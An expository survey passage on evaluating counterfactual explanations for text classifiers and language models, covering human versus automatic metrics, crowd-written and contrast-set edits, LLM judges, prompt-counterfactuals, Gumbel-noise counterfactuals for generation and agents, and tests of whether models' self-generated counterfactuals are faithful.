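Dobiczek, Altmeyer and Liem (2025), in *Natural Language Counterfactual Explanations in Financial Text Classification*, compared automatic scores with ratings by lay people and experts, using sentences from speeches, minutes and press conferences of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee. A RoBERTa classifier labelled each sentence "hawkish" (favouring tighter monetary policy), "dovish" (favouring looser policy) or "neutral". For each sentence, they chose a target label at random, generated up to five counterfactuals with each method and kept the most successful one.

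Native English speakers gave 1,500 fluency ratings, on a scale of 1 to 5, to edits of 100 sentences. Central-bank employees rated the edits to five of those sentences for fluency and plausibility. The flip rate in the table counts only flips to the target label.

| Measure | PPLM | Polyjuice | RELITC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 51% | 34% | 74% |
| Normalised edit distance | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.14 |
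| Perplexity (GPT-2) | 37.0 | 91.0 | 100.9 |
| Fluency, lay raters | 2.86 | 3.40 | 3.43 |
| Fluency, experts | 2.26 | 3.45 | 3.90 |
| Plausibility, experts | 1.83 | 2.45 | 2.12 |

Perplexity ranked the methods in the reverse order of both groups' fluency ratings. PPLM had by far the best perplexity, but the experts' main complaint was that it left sentences unfinished. It stops writing at a fixed length, and perplexity doesn't penalize a missing ending. PPLM also uses GPT-2 to write, which could also help explain its low perplexity, but Dobiczek and colleagues found no major differences when they calculated perplexity with other language models.

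RELITC had the highest flip rate, the smallest edits and the worst perplexity, yet people rated its sentences the most fluent. At least for these three methods, the usual trade-off between changing the label and writing fluently therefore appeared in the perplexity scores but not in the human ratings. GPT-2's scores and human ratings also conflicted for CREST's film reviews in the tests by Treviso and colleagues.

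Across individual edits, the correlation between perplexity and lay fluency ratings was −0.06, which is indistinguishable from zero. Edit distance correlated more strongly with fluency ratings, at −0.21 for lay raters and −0.56 for experts, so people tended to rate smaller edits as more fluent. A likely reason is that a lightly edited sentence keeps most of its original, fluent wording. In CEval, by contrast, Llama 2 made the largest edits and received the best grades. Dobiczek and colleagues attribute the difference to their specialised texts, but CEval's grades came from ChatGPT, not from people.

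None of the automatic scores correlated significantly with plausibility, though five sentences per method are too few to rule out a correlation. The experts rated Polyjuice as more plausible because RELITC misused technical terms, sometimes contradicting the rest of the sentence. On the five sentences that both groups rated, lay and expert fluency scores differed by at most 0.22 points, which suggests that lay raters can judge fluency even in a specialised field. Experts are still needed to judge whether a central banker could have made the statement.

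The choice of embedding also matters. Dobiczek and colleagues took their embeddings from the classifier's last layer. RELITC had the largest embedding distance even though it made the smallest edits, while Polyjuice, which flipped the fewest labels, had the smallest distance. The last layer separates the labels, so an edit that flips the label will tend to move the text's embedding further. The differences between methods were small, but this kind of distance may give successful edits worse scores.

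The broadest comparison with human ratings uses tabular data instead of text. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) asked 167 people to rate 85 counterfactuals for predictions of mushroom toxicity, obesity level or heart disease. Participants judged accuracy, understandability, plausibility, detail and satisfaction, which the researchers combined into one quality score. Six of the seven automatic metrics, including the number of changed features and the distance from the original, had correlations with this score below 0.1 in absolute value. The seventh, which compares how close the counterfactual lies to training examples of its new class and of other classes, had a correlation of 0.31.

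The scores' correlations with the ratings also varied by dataset. Several were moderately to strongly negative for mushrooms, most were positive for obesity, and none was significant for heart disease. Liedeker and colleagues then trained five kinds of model to predict the ratings from every combination of the seven scores. On average, each kind predicted worse than guessing the mean rating. With only 25 to 30 counterfactuals per dataset, the study could reliably detect only strong relationships. It is also indirect evidence about text, because tables have no equivalent of fluent prose. Still, it does not support the idea that reporting several weak scores together makes up for the lack of human ratings.

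## Whether the correct label changes too

A flip rate measures how often edits change the explained model's answer, but not how often they change the correct answer. Suppose methods A and B each edit 100 film reviews, and each method changes the classifier's answer for 80 of them. Readers might agree with the new answer for 75 of A's 80 changes but only 20 of B's. Both methods have a flip rate of 0.8, but A's edits mostly show the classifier responding to real changes in the opinion a review expresses, while B's mostly show it making mistakes.

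### Four combinations

The table gives an example of each combination for "The plot drags, but the acting is superb", which the classifier correctly labels positive. The probabilities are again invented.

| Edited review | Probability of "positive" | Answer changes? | True label changes? | What the edit suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plot drags, but the acting is wooden. | 0.07 | yes | yes | sensible use of evidence |
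| The plot drags, but the acting is faultless. | 0.38 | yes | no | reliance on a shortcut, or an adversarial example |
| The plot drags, and the acting is far from superb. | 0.84 | no | yes | failure to notice a real change |
| The plot drags, but the acting is excellent. | 0.93 | no | no | an edit with no effect |

The classifier's response to the "wooden" edit is what we would expect if it used the same evidence as a reader, but it doesn't prove that it does. If an edit also changed a closing "9/10" to "3/10", a classifier that looked only at ratings would label both versions correctly. Such coincidences are more likely with large edits because they change many things at once.

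*Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) calls an error "fickle" when the model's answer changes but the true label does not, as with "faultless", and "obstinate" when the reverse happens, as with "far from superb". A search for counterfactuals never reports obstinate errors, because it discards every edit that leaves the answer unchanged.

These readings assume that the classifier was right about the original text. If it was wrong, an edit that changes its answer but not the correct label may correct the mistake.

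Wang and colleagues say in their survey that a counterfactual, unlike an adversarial example, should ideally change a human reader's answer as well as the model's, but their formal definition does not require this.

### Edits written by crowd workers

The best-known collection of edits that change the true label comes from Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. They asked crowd workers to reverse the opinion in 2,500 IMDb reviews while keeping the text coherent and avoiding unnecessary changes. For 2,500 SNLI pairs, workers edited only the premise or only the hypothesis to fit each of the other two labels, producing four new pairs from each original. The instructions concerned the true label, not any classifier's answer.

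The researchers read every edited review and rejected about 2%, and three other workers checked each SNLI edit. Editing a review took about five minutes. The researchers paid workers $0.65 per edit and $0.15 per check, for a total of $10,778.14.

Some workers swapped adjectives, while others added "supposed to be" before "fantastic" or put "deep" in sarcastic quotation marks. When two workers edited the same review, the positions they both changed made up, on average, only 25.5% of the positions that either changed, and 16.2% in the longest reviews. A human edit is therefore one of many that would reverse a review's sentiment, which makes the low overlap between MiCE's edits and human ones less surprising.

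Kaushik and colleagues then trained classifiers on different mixtures of original and revised reviews. The table shows each classifier's accuracy on original reviews, then on revised ones. The LSTM is an older type of neural network that reads a text word by word.

| Training reviews | Support vector machine | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0%, 51.0% | 79.3%, 55.7% | 87.4%, 82.2% |
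| 1,700 revised | 58.3%, 91.2% | 62.5%, 89.1% | 80.4%, 90.8% |
| 3,400 original | 85.1%, 54.3% | 80.4%, 59.6% | 90.2%, 86.1% |
| 1,700 of each | 83.7%, 87.3% | 81.5%, 92.0% | 88.5%, 95.1% |

After training on original reviews only, the support vector machine was no more accurate than guessing on the revised ones. Because there are only two labels, every mistake on a revised review means the classifier gave the label that was correct before the edit. BERT gave the new correct label far more often. Training on both kinds of review raised all three classifiers' accuracy on the revised ones, with little or no loss of accuracy on the originals.

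The mixture works because the workers left irrelevant words alone. In the original reviews, "horror" is associated with negative labels and "romantic" with positive ones. When a worker turns a negative review of a horror film into a positive one, "horror" stays. In the combined data, the word therefore appears about equally often with each label and no longer predicts either.

Part of the gain could come from learning the workers' style, since a BERT classifier could tell revised reviews from original ones 77.3% of the time. But BERT also improved on reviews the workers had not revised. Training on the mixture instead of 3,400 originals raised its accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews.

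The failures on SNLI were worse. A BERT classifier trained on 500,000 original pairs was 90.4% accurate on ordinary pairs but only 54.3% accurate on pairs with a revised premise. Another, trained on 8,300 pairs, most of them revised, reached 64.6% on the revised premises but only 73.5% on ordinary pairs.

In a further test, an LSTM that saw only the hypothesis labeled 69.0% of ordinary pairs correctly, compared with 34.7% for always choosing the most common label. The hypotheses evidently contain clues to the label, which the LSTM used as a shortcut. When workers revised the premise, the correct label changed but the hypothesis and its clues stayed the same, and the LSTM's accuracy fell to 15.4%.

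### Contrast sets

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020), researchers who knew each dataset well edited its test examples, usually so that the true label changed. For instance, in a question about which of two events came first, changing "once she was picked as a NASA astronaut" to "before she was picked" reverses the order. The edited versions of one original example form a contrast set.

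A model is consistent on a contrast set if it gets every text in it right. Let C(x) contain the original and its edits, and let t(z) be the true label of text z. Over N sets,

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\bigl[f(z) = t(z)\ \text{for every } z \in C(x_i)\bigr]$$

If a model gets an original and two of its three edits right, that set counts as a failure. Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets, including these:

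| Dataset and model | Original test | Edited texts | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, BERT | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8% |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions), RoBERTa | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0% |
| Quoref (what a phrase refers to), XLNet | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9% |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic), MTMSN | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0% |

The scores in the middle columns are accuracy for IMDb and BoolQ, and F1 for the other two. Consistency is not comparable between datasets because the number of edits per original varies. IMDb has one, while BoolQ has about five, which gives a model more chances to fail.

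The edited texts were not much harder for people. Researchers who had not written the edits scored 94.3% on original IMDb reviews and 93.9% on edited ones. On Quoref, their score fell from 95.2 to 88.4, less than half the model's drop.

Gardner and colleagues warn that a contrast set can reveal errors in a model's decision boundary near a text but cannot prove the boundary correct there, because nobody can label every possible edit. They also kept models out of the editing, because people who see a model's answers tend to write edits that target that model's weaknesses.

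### Checking the true label without people

Most studies use a model, called a judge, instead of a human reader to label the edited text. According to the survey by Wang and colleagues, the judge may be a classifier fine-tuned for the task or several models that vote. The model being explained cannot be the judge, because its answer is what the study is testing.

Any other model used to check the label has its own decision boundary and shortcuts. A second classifier trained on the same film reviews may also react to the "fault" in "faultless" and confirm a change of opinion that no reader would see. Similarly, a generator that misinterprets "neutral" will write wrong edits and then approve them if it checks its own work. Language models may also accept wrong labels when asked to confirm them, as Nguyen and colleagues found with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

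One way to avoid the problem is to ask for edits that keep the true label. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did this when they used language models to write test data, because they had no human labels to confirm that an edit had changed the true label. Their DistilBERT classifier was 93.4% accurate on original IMDb reviews and 95.4% accurate on versions GPT-4o had edited to be harder, so those edits were too easy to be a useful test. On SNLI, accuracy fell from 86.3% to 57.4% with GPT-3.5's edits. But nobody checked that the labels had stayed the same, so some of DistilBERT's apparent errors may be correct answers to sentence pairs whose relation the edits had changed.

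In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang and colleagues tested which judges come closest to people. Five Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models wrote edits to AG News, SST-2 and SNLI, using FIZLE and the same group's earlier feature-based method. The judges had different relationships to the generator:

- the generator itself
- another model from the same family, such as Qwen2.5-72B for edits by Qwen2.5-7B
- a distilled model, with the generator's size and architecture but further training on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model from another family
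- an independent model fine-tuned on the dataset, either BERT or RoBERTa
- an independent model without that training, either Phi4-14B or Mistral-Large.

Ninety native English speakers labelled 45 edits for each combination of generator, method and dataset. For each relationship, Wang and colleagues counted how often a judge's flip rate was the closest to the human rate and divided that by how often it was the furthest away. The ratio was 2.17 for independent models without fine-tuning, 0.83 for distilled models and 0.54 for fine-tuned independent models.

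Doing well on the original task did not make a model a good judge of whether the label had changed. BERT and RoBERTa scored about 95% on ordinary AG News articles, compared with about 80% for Phi4-14B and Mistral-Large. Yet BERT found fewer changes of topic than people did for every generator and method, by 10 to 68 percentage points.

Even the best judges differed from people by 22.78 percentage points on average, and Wang and colleagues conclude that a fully automatic process is not good enough. But some of this gap probably reflects people's errors rather than the judges'. People decided that every SNLI edit had changed the label, for all five generators and both methods, which is hard to believe given the copied sentences and contradictions that Nguyen and colleagues found in such edits. Wang and colleagues suggest that their participants relied too much on inserted keywords. Participants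 also agreed only moderately with each other, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.55 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

The comparison also uses overall rates, so a judge could match the human rate while disagreeing with the humans about which edits succeeded. The human rates are based on fewer edits (45 each) than the judges' rates.

Some edited texts have no clear correct label for a judge to identify. Llama 3 70B edited a baseball report to turn it into business news. In its version, the pitcher Randy Johnson "struck out 14 deals in 8 1/3 quarters" and his team ended a losing streak "in the stock market". A distilled Llama model was uncertain between the two topics and chose business, but the text is nonsense under either label.

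### Changing one property at a time

An edit can also test how strongly a model responds to one property of a text, whether or not any label changes. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) had crowd workers edit 2,299 restaurant reviews to change the opinion of the food, service, ambiance or noise while keeping everything else the same. The originals and edited versions totalled 15,089 texts. Five people rated each text from one to five stars and labelled its opinion of all four aspects.

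In the paper's simplified example, the review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" has a four-star rating. Making the waiter friendly raises the rating to five, and making the lobster terrible lowers it to two. For 99% of the edits, most raters agreed that the chosen aspect had changed as intended. Many edits were large, though, because a reviewer may mention the food in several places.

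If x is the original and x_{c→c′} is the version in which one aspect changes from c to c′, the effect on the model is

$$\text{effect} = f(x_{c \to c'}) - f(x)$$

where f gives the model's predicted rating, or its probability for each number of stars. The same subtraction with the human ratings shows how much the answer ought to change. The table compares the average effects for a BERT classifier when an aspect goes from negative to positive.

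| Aspect | Change in people's rating | Change in BERT's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 stars | 1.90 stars |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues consider BERT well aligned with people, and it does give food the most weight and noise the least. But it gives service about 45% more weight than people do. A flip rate would not reveal this, because BERT's predictions move in the right direction but too far.

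Comparing reviews that praise the food with reviews that criticise it would give a misleading estimate of how food affects a model's rating, because restaurants with good food often have good service too. Service is a confounder here, a second property that varies along with the one under study. Suppose a model adds two stars for good food and one for good service, and the two always occur together in the data. The comparison would show a three-star difference, while an edit that changes only the food would show the correct difference of two.

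Human edits are expensive, so researchers want methods that can estimate these effects without them. Abraham and colleagues tested several methods meant to measure a concept's influence on a model. Most did worse than a simple baseline that replaces the edited review with another real review containing the desired combination of opinions. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for such explanations, still cites that result as evidence that many popular methods estimate causal effects poorly.

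In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) had a language model write the edit. The prompt names the aspect to change and the confounders to hold fixed. It should not hold fixed anything that the aspect affects, unless the aim is to measure only the direct effect. For example, if loud music spoils the ambiance, an edit that adds loud music may need to change the ambiance too.

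They also developed a cheaper method, which trains a small model to find the most suitable existing review. ChatGPT writes edits for the training stage only, and finding a match afterwards is up to 1,000 times faster than writing an edit. To score each method, they compared its estimated effect with the effect of the human edit x^h:

$$\text{error} = \text{average of } \mathrm{Dist}\bigl(f(x^h) - f(x),\; f(x^m) - f(x)\bigr)$$

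where x^m is the method's own edit or matched review. The next table averages the errors over three distance measures and five explained models: DistilBERT, BERT, RoBERTa and the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2.

| Source of the comparison text | Error with one text | Error with ten texts |
|---|---|---|
| T5 trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT with three worked examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
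| ChatGPT without examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Gat and colleagues' matching model | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Matching on the four opinions (*CEBaB* baseline) | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Random review with the new value | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Written edits were much more accurate than matched reviews, which differ from the original in style, length and whatever else the reviewer mentioned. When Gat and colleagues added the human edits to the pool of reviews, their matching model's error fell to 0.09, so its main limitation is the lack of close matches. T5 had an advantage because it was trained on human edits from the same collection as the test data.

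Gat and colleagues also propose a minimum requirement called order-faithfulness. If a method ranks one change above another, the first must have the larger average effect on the model. They prove that counterfactual methods always meet this requirement, whereas methods that use only observed texts can fail when there is a hidden confounder. The proof assumes that the model's average answer to the approximate counterfactuals equals its average answer under the real change. ChatGPT's edits may not satisfy that assumption, so the measured errors are better evidence than the proof of how far to trust the edits.

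### Explanations and training data need different standards

An edit meant to explain a model should count as valid if it changes that model's answer, even if the true label stays the same. People should still label at least a sample of the valid edits, because the true label is needed to interpret them. Ross and colleagues planted a fault in a classifier with the phrase "It is interesting to note that". An edit that changed the classifier's answer only by moving this phrase would not change the true label, so a filter that required the true label to change would remove the clearest evidence of the fault.

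For training data, the true label matters, whether or not the edit fooled an earlier model. An explanation has to involve the model, because a developer wants to find the model's peculiarities. Wang and colleagues draw the same distinction in *Truth or Twist?*, and it also explains why Gardner and colleagues were right to keep models out of the editing.

Labels from a judge are a risky substitute for human labels. Wang and colleagues trained BERT on 500 original texts per dataset, then added edits labelled by various judges. Accuracy on ordinary test texts rose in nearly every case, though the extra text alone might explain that. But on AG News edits labelled by people, none of the 35 combinations of generator and judge beat the 30.7% accuracy of a BERT trained without edits.

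Edits that fool a classifier without changing the true label can also be used as training data with their original label, so that the classifier learns to treat "faultless" as positive. Training on too many of them may do harm. In experiments on inference and paraphrase detection, Chen and colleagues found that standard training against fickle errors can make a model more obstinate. A classifier that learns to ignore small changes may also ignore those that change the true label, so their own training method uses both edits that keep the label and edits that change it.

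## Explaining generated text instead of a label

When a language model writes a story or gives advice, its output has no label for an edit to change. Almost any edit to the prompt changes the wording of the response, but so can running the same prompt again, because the model samples each token at random according to the probabilities it computes. A counterfactual explanation therefore has to specify which property of the response should change, and by how much.

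### A score and a threshold

Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, run each prompt several times and score the outputs with a classifier. In one example, they gave GPT-2 the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog" 100 times. The sentiment of the stories varied widely but was negative on average. The counterfactual explanation is that removing "horrible" raises the average above zero, although GPT-2 still wrote many negative stories without it. If the user had instead asked what would make very negative stories rare, the explanation might have been different, or there might have been none.

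A prompt-counterfactual explanation adapts Martens and Provost's definition for word deletion, using the combined score of the outputs instead of the class. It is a set of words whose removal brings the score down to a chosen threshold, when removing only part of the set does not. The user chooses how to combine the scores. An average suits sentiment, but the share of toxic outputs is more useful for toxicity, since even a few toxic outputs may be too many.

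The search also resembles Martens and Provost's, but it masks words with underscores instead of deleting them, and every test requires a new set of outputs. It stops after finding five explanations or after 60 seconds. With ten outputs per test, a ten-word prompt needs 110 outputs, including ten for the unmasked prompt, before the search tries any pairs of words.

### Slant, toxicity and sentiment

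Goethals and colleagues tested the method on two small models, LLaMA 3.1-8B and OLMo-2-1B. In the first case study, the models continued news headlines as articles, and a classifier labelled each article left, centre or right. The researchers looked for words that made most of the articles right-leaning, with a threshold of 5 in 10. For "RFK Jr. challenges Trump to debate after 'Democrat plant' accusation", both models started at 8 in 10:

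| Model | Masked | Right-leaning articles, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | RFK | 8/10 | 3/10 |
| LLaMA | accusation, after | 8/10 | 3/10 |
| OLMo | Trump | 8/10 | 0/10 |
| OLMo | 'Democrat | 8/10 | 0/10 |
| OLMo | accusation | 8/10 | 0/10 |
| OLMo | challenges | 8/10 | 1/10 |
| OLMo | to | 8/10 | 1/10 |

Ten articles is a small sample for this test. If masking a word had no effect and 80% of the articles still leaned right, the word would reach the threshold by chance about 3% of the time, and with ten words there is a 28% chance that at least one would. Chance cannot explain results of 0 or 1 in 10, but the underscores might. A headline with a gap looks like a fill-in exercise, and if the model stops writing news whenever the prompt contains one, almost any masked word will seem important. That could be why masking "to" worked about as well as masking "Trump". Inserting a gap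 without removing a word would be a useful control.

For toxicity, the researchers ran 1,000 prompts 100 times each, kept those that most often led to toxic text, and set the threshold at 5 in 100. LLaMA's worst prompt, a fragment ending in "band of merry Trump-", had 27 toxic continuations. Masking the word "a" reduced them to zero.

The third study masked whole sentences in long story prompts. For a prompt about the death penalty, the average negative sentiment of LLaMA's output fell from 1.00 to 0.00 when the search masked only the instruction "Finish the following story." The sentiment tool gives a score of 0 to any text without emotional words, even an empty one, so the model may have written very little.

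The paper reports that the search failed for a small number of stories, but not how many prompts had no explanation overall. Its appendix lists about 80 of the headlines and only two story prompts. The search found no explanation for four of those headlines with LLaMA and one of those story prompts with OLMo. It may fail because time runs out, or because the model behaves the same way whatever the prompt. Goethals and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot explain such default behaviour.

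They also tested whether the explanations carry over to new prompts. OLMo wrote right-leaning articles in 49.8% of runs on unseen headlines containing many of the 20 words that the explanations most often implicated, compared with 38.3% for random headlines. Replacing those words with synonyms lowered the figure to 31.4%. This is better evidence than the individual explanations, because the new headlines had no gaps. But they did not replace 20 other words for comparison, and the sentiment study suggests that such a comparison matters. In that study, paraphrasing the sentences named in the explanations lowered OLMo's negative sentiment from 0.39 to 0.28, but paraphrasing random sentences also lowered it, to 0.31.

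### CELL: comparing two responses

Instead of rating each response separately, Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar (2024), in *CELL your Model*, score the new response against the original one. Their method, CELL, looks for the prompt x that solves

$$\min_x\; f(x_0, x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g\bigl(x_0,\, LLM(x_0),\, LLM(x)\bigr) \ge \delta$$

Here x₀ is the original prompt, f counts the replacements in it, and g measures how much the response has changed in the respect the user cares about. One version of g uses a natural language inference model, such as one trained on SNLI-style pairs, to estimate whether the new response contradicts the old one. Another uses a model of human preferences to measure how much less helpful the new response is.

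CELL replaces words with suggestions from T5, so its prompts have no gaps. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B's answer to a question about right-wing conservatism was that political trends are complex. When the question was only about conservatism, the model gave a contradictory answer. In another example, the model gave an informative answer to a question about its job only after CELL changed "worst" to "most important".

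The simpler search, m-CELL, tries replacing every word, keeps the best result and repeats. For a prompt of n words, this can take n(n + 1)/2 calls to the model, or 5,050 for 100 words. CELL instead works within a fixed limit on calls. It starts from several edited prompts, some new and some from earlier rounds, and tries a few further edits of each. It then keeps the half that scored best and tries more edits of those. When the model had to summarise long news articles, the number of calls levelled off as the articles got longer.

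The table shows the share of 500 prompts for which each search found a sufficient change. The numbers in brackets are the edit distance as a share of the prompt's length.

| Required change, and words replaced at a time | m-CELL, Llama 8B | CELL, Llama 8B | m-CELL, Llama 70B | CELL, Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less helpful, one | 85% (0.12) | 89% (0.16) | 88% (0.13) | 88% (0.17) |
| Less helpful, two | 90% (0.19) | 95% (0.21) | 89% (0.17) | 95% (0.22) |
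| Contradictory, one | 56% (0.17) | 58% (0.19) | 62% (0.16) | 66% (0.19) |
| Contradictory, two | 59% (0.25) | 71% (0.26) | 66% (0.24) | 79% (0.25) |

Contradictions are harder to produce than less helpful answers. When Llama 8B was asked to write the contrasting prompts itself, they led to a contradiction 12–15% of the time, compared with 75–85% for CELL, depending on the sampling temperature (how random the model's choices are). However, Llama had one attempt per prompt, while CELL had many and could check each one.

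CELL also uses only one response per prompt, so it may count random variation as the effect of an edit. Its success rate rose from 75% at a temperature of 0.25 to 84–85% at temperatures above 1, as one would expect if some contradictions were accidental. Running the original and edited prompts several times, as Goethals and colleagues do, would expose these cases.

### Changing the prompt but not the randomness

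"Counterfactual" has a second meaning in work on generated text. The researcher chooses an edit and asks what the model would have written with the same random choices, rather than searching for an edit that changes the output. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model writes that its favourite colour is blue, "the color of the sea". If the researcher changes "blue" to "purple", the model continues with "the color of lavender" when it reuses the original random choices, but may thank the user for asking when it makes new ones.

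To reuse the randomness, one has to separate it from the model's probabilities. The Gumbel-max method does this by giving every token t a random number u_t and choosing the token with the highest total:

$$t^* = \arg\max_t\,\bigl(\log p_t + u_t\bigr), \qquad u_t = -\log(-\log r_t)$$

where p_t is the token's probability and r_t is a random number between 0 and 1. This formula for u_t, which gives it a Gumbel distribution, ensures that the method chooses each token with exactly probability p_t.

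Suppose a model is writing a film review and has reached "The acting is". To keep the example small, only three tokens can come next. Each cell gives an invented probability, then the total, with the winner in bold.

| Token | Noise u | "Review this film" | "Review this slow film" | "Praise this film" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.2 | 0.5, −0.49 | 0.4, −0.72 | **0.7, −0.16** |
| wooden | 1.1 | **0.3, −0.10** | **0.4, 0.18** | 0.1, −1.20 |
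| decent | 0.4 | 0.2, −1.21 | 0.2, −1.21 | 0.2, −1.21 |

The original prompt produces "wooden". With the same noise, the prompt about a slow film also produces "wooden", although a new random draw would produce it only 40% of the time. The request for praise changes the word to "superb".

The second column illustrates a property called counterfactual stability. Another token can replace the original choice only if its probability has grown by a larger factor than the original's. Between the first two prompts, the probability of "wooden" grew by a third, while "superb" became less likely and "decent" stayed the same, so neither could replace it.

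Chatzi and colleagues store the state of the random-number generator at each token so that they can recreate the sampling noise. They had Llama 3 8B-Instruct write a story about a Captain Lyra, then changed her name to Maeve and regenerated the story with the same noise. The two stories were almost identical until the captain found her island, but Lyra's ended in regret and Maeve's with the return of her lost love. Because the noise was the same, the different ending must come from the name's effect on the model's probabilities.

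The method can also reveal biases that averages hide. Llama generated census records for 114 people, in which men and women had the same median income. Changing a man's sex to female and regenerating the rest of his record with the same noise usually left his income unchanged or lowered it, while changing a woman's sex to male usually left hers unchanged or raised it.

For texts with no recorded noise, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, 2024) draw noise that would have produced the observed words. They use this method to study changes to the model instead of the prompt. After an edit meant to make GPT2-XL place the Louvre in Rome, the counterfactual versions of unrelated Wikipedia-style sentences still differed from the originals by 10–15%. McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (*Gumbel Machine*, 2026) scale the recovered noise up or down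 to control how closely an improved version of a student's essay follows the original.

These counterfactuals depend on the sampling method as well as on the model. Another method lays the probabilities end to end from 0 to 1 and chooses the token at a random point. If that point is 0.75, the first prompt in the table and the request for praise would both produce "wooden". Both methods match the model's probabilities, so nobody can tell from its ordinary outputs which counterfactual is right.

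Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues that simply running the new prompt gives a legitimate counterfactual. Beckers also objects that Gumbel noise favours outputs close to the original, whereas a counterfactual explanation needs a small edit that changes the output a lot. This objection is a good reason to use new random draws when looking for the words that make a model's stories negative or toxic. Shared noise is more useful for tracing how a chosen edit changed one particular text.

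### From tokens to actions

Keeping the same tokens can give the wrong answer when the model is an agent, whose outputs are actions in an environment. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent in a text game that meets a bear and chooses option 2, which is to hide. The question is what the agent would have done if it had met a lion instead and option 2 had meant "face the lion". Reusing the noise makes "2" more likely, so this method predicts that an agent that hid from the bear would confront the lion.

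Pona and colleagues therefore carry over the meaning of the action:

1. Label the original action with an abstract value, here "cautious".
2. Infer from that value how likely the agent would be to act cautiously or boldly in the new situation.
3. Divide those probabilities among the new options with the matching value, in proportion to how likely the model was to choose each.

Suppose the model gives the three lion options probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and that option 2 is bold while the other two are cautious. If step 2 raises the probability of a cautious option to 90%, the options' probabilities become 0.54, 0.10 and 0.36. The method needs only samples from the model, but it needs many. Someone also has to choose the abstraction or have another language model find one.

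In one test, Pona and colleagues altered GPT2-XL so that it would write biographies of women instead of men. The most likely profession changed in 4% of the abstract counterfactuals and 40% of the token-level ones. They count the lower figure as better, but they built the method to preserve the profession. If the alteration did change which professions the model wrote about, the token-level counterfactuals may be more informative.

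An agent's results also depend on chance events in its environment. Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026), in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, consider an operator who asks a Llama 3 8B agent to configure a mobile network and then wonders how a different request would have turned out. They reuse the agent's noise and use a simulator to infer the network conditions from the recorded results. The predicted data speeds had an average error of 0.15, compared with 0.28 for running the new request on the network itself under new random conditions.

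## Whether a model's own counterfactuals change its answer

In most of the experiments described so far, one model made the prediction and another wrote the edit, but a language model can do both. After it labels a film review "positive", the user can ask it for the smallest change that would have made it answer "negative". The edited review is a self-generated counterfactual. Getting one takes a single extra prompt, and anyone can give the edited review back to the model to check whether its answer changes to "negative".

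A model's edit of its own input could in principle be better than one from an outside generator. A language model that edits a review for a BERT classifier has to infer what BERT responds to. When it edits a review for itself, the same weights produce both the edit and the answer, so it might be able to predict its own responses, even ones that an outside generator would not.

### The three-step test

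Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, introduced the test that later studies adapted:

1. The model answers a question about a text.
2. It edits the text so that it would give a different answer, changing as little as possible.
3. In a new session, it answers the same question about the edited text.

The counterfactual counts as faithful if the model's last answer is the one the edit was meant to produce. The share of faithful counterfactuals is thus a flip rate for a model that writes its own counterfactuals.

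The model must label the edited review in a new session because the old conversation contains the request for the edit. Suppose a model is told to make the review of the dragging plot negative and only changes "superb" to "decent", which would not be enough to change its label. If it then labels the new review in the same conversation, it may answer "negative" because it can still see the instruction.

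In an example from the paper, Llama 2 70B classifies a biology graduate as not a good fit for a senior software job. Its edit changes the biology degree to one in computer science, and in a new session it answers "yes". This shows that changing the degree was enough to reverse the answer. Madsen and colleagues go further and conclude that the biology degree was the reason for the rejection, but a different edit, such as adding ten years of programming experience, might also have reversed it.

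A failed test is harder to interpret than a passed one, because another prompt might have produced a better edit. Madsen and colleagues therefore tried six prompt wordings with Llama 2 70B and found that the choice made little difference. Some wordings referred to how "you" would classify the text, some to how "a human" would, and some to neither.

### Easy and hard tasks

Madsen and colleagues tested five models from 2023: Llama 2 (7B and 70B), Falcon (7B and 40B) and Mistral 7B. The tasks used IMDb film reviews, sentence pairs in which one sentence may follow from the other, and two sets of multiple-choice questions about short stories. Llama 2 and Mistral passed the test consistently only on the film reviews, and Falcon did badly on every task.

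Madsen and colleagues also tested two other kinds of self-explanation, in which the model either lists the words it needs for its answer or blanks them out. These explanations count as faithful if the model can no longer answer without those words. On film reviews, counterfactuals were the most faithful kind for Llama 2, word lists for Mistral and blanked-out texts for Falcon 40B. Because the result depends on the model, the task and the kind of explanation, they advise against trusting self-explanations in general.

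The experiment excluded every text that the model had first answered incorrectly. The edits were aimed at the opposite of the true label, so a model that had already called a favourable review negative could pass by returning it unchanged. The exclusion is reasonable, but it removes the texts on which the model departs from an ordinary reading, where knowledge of its own behaviour would be most useful.

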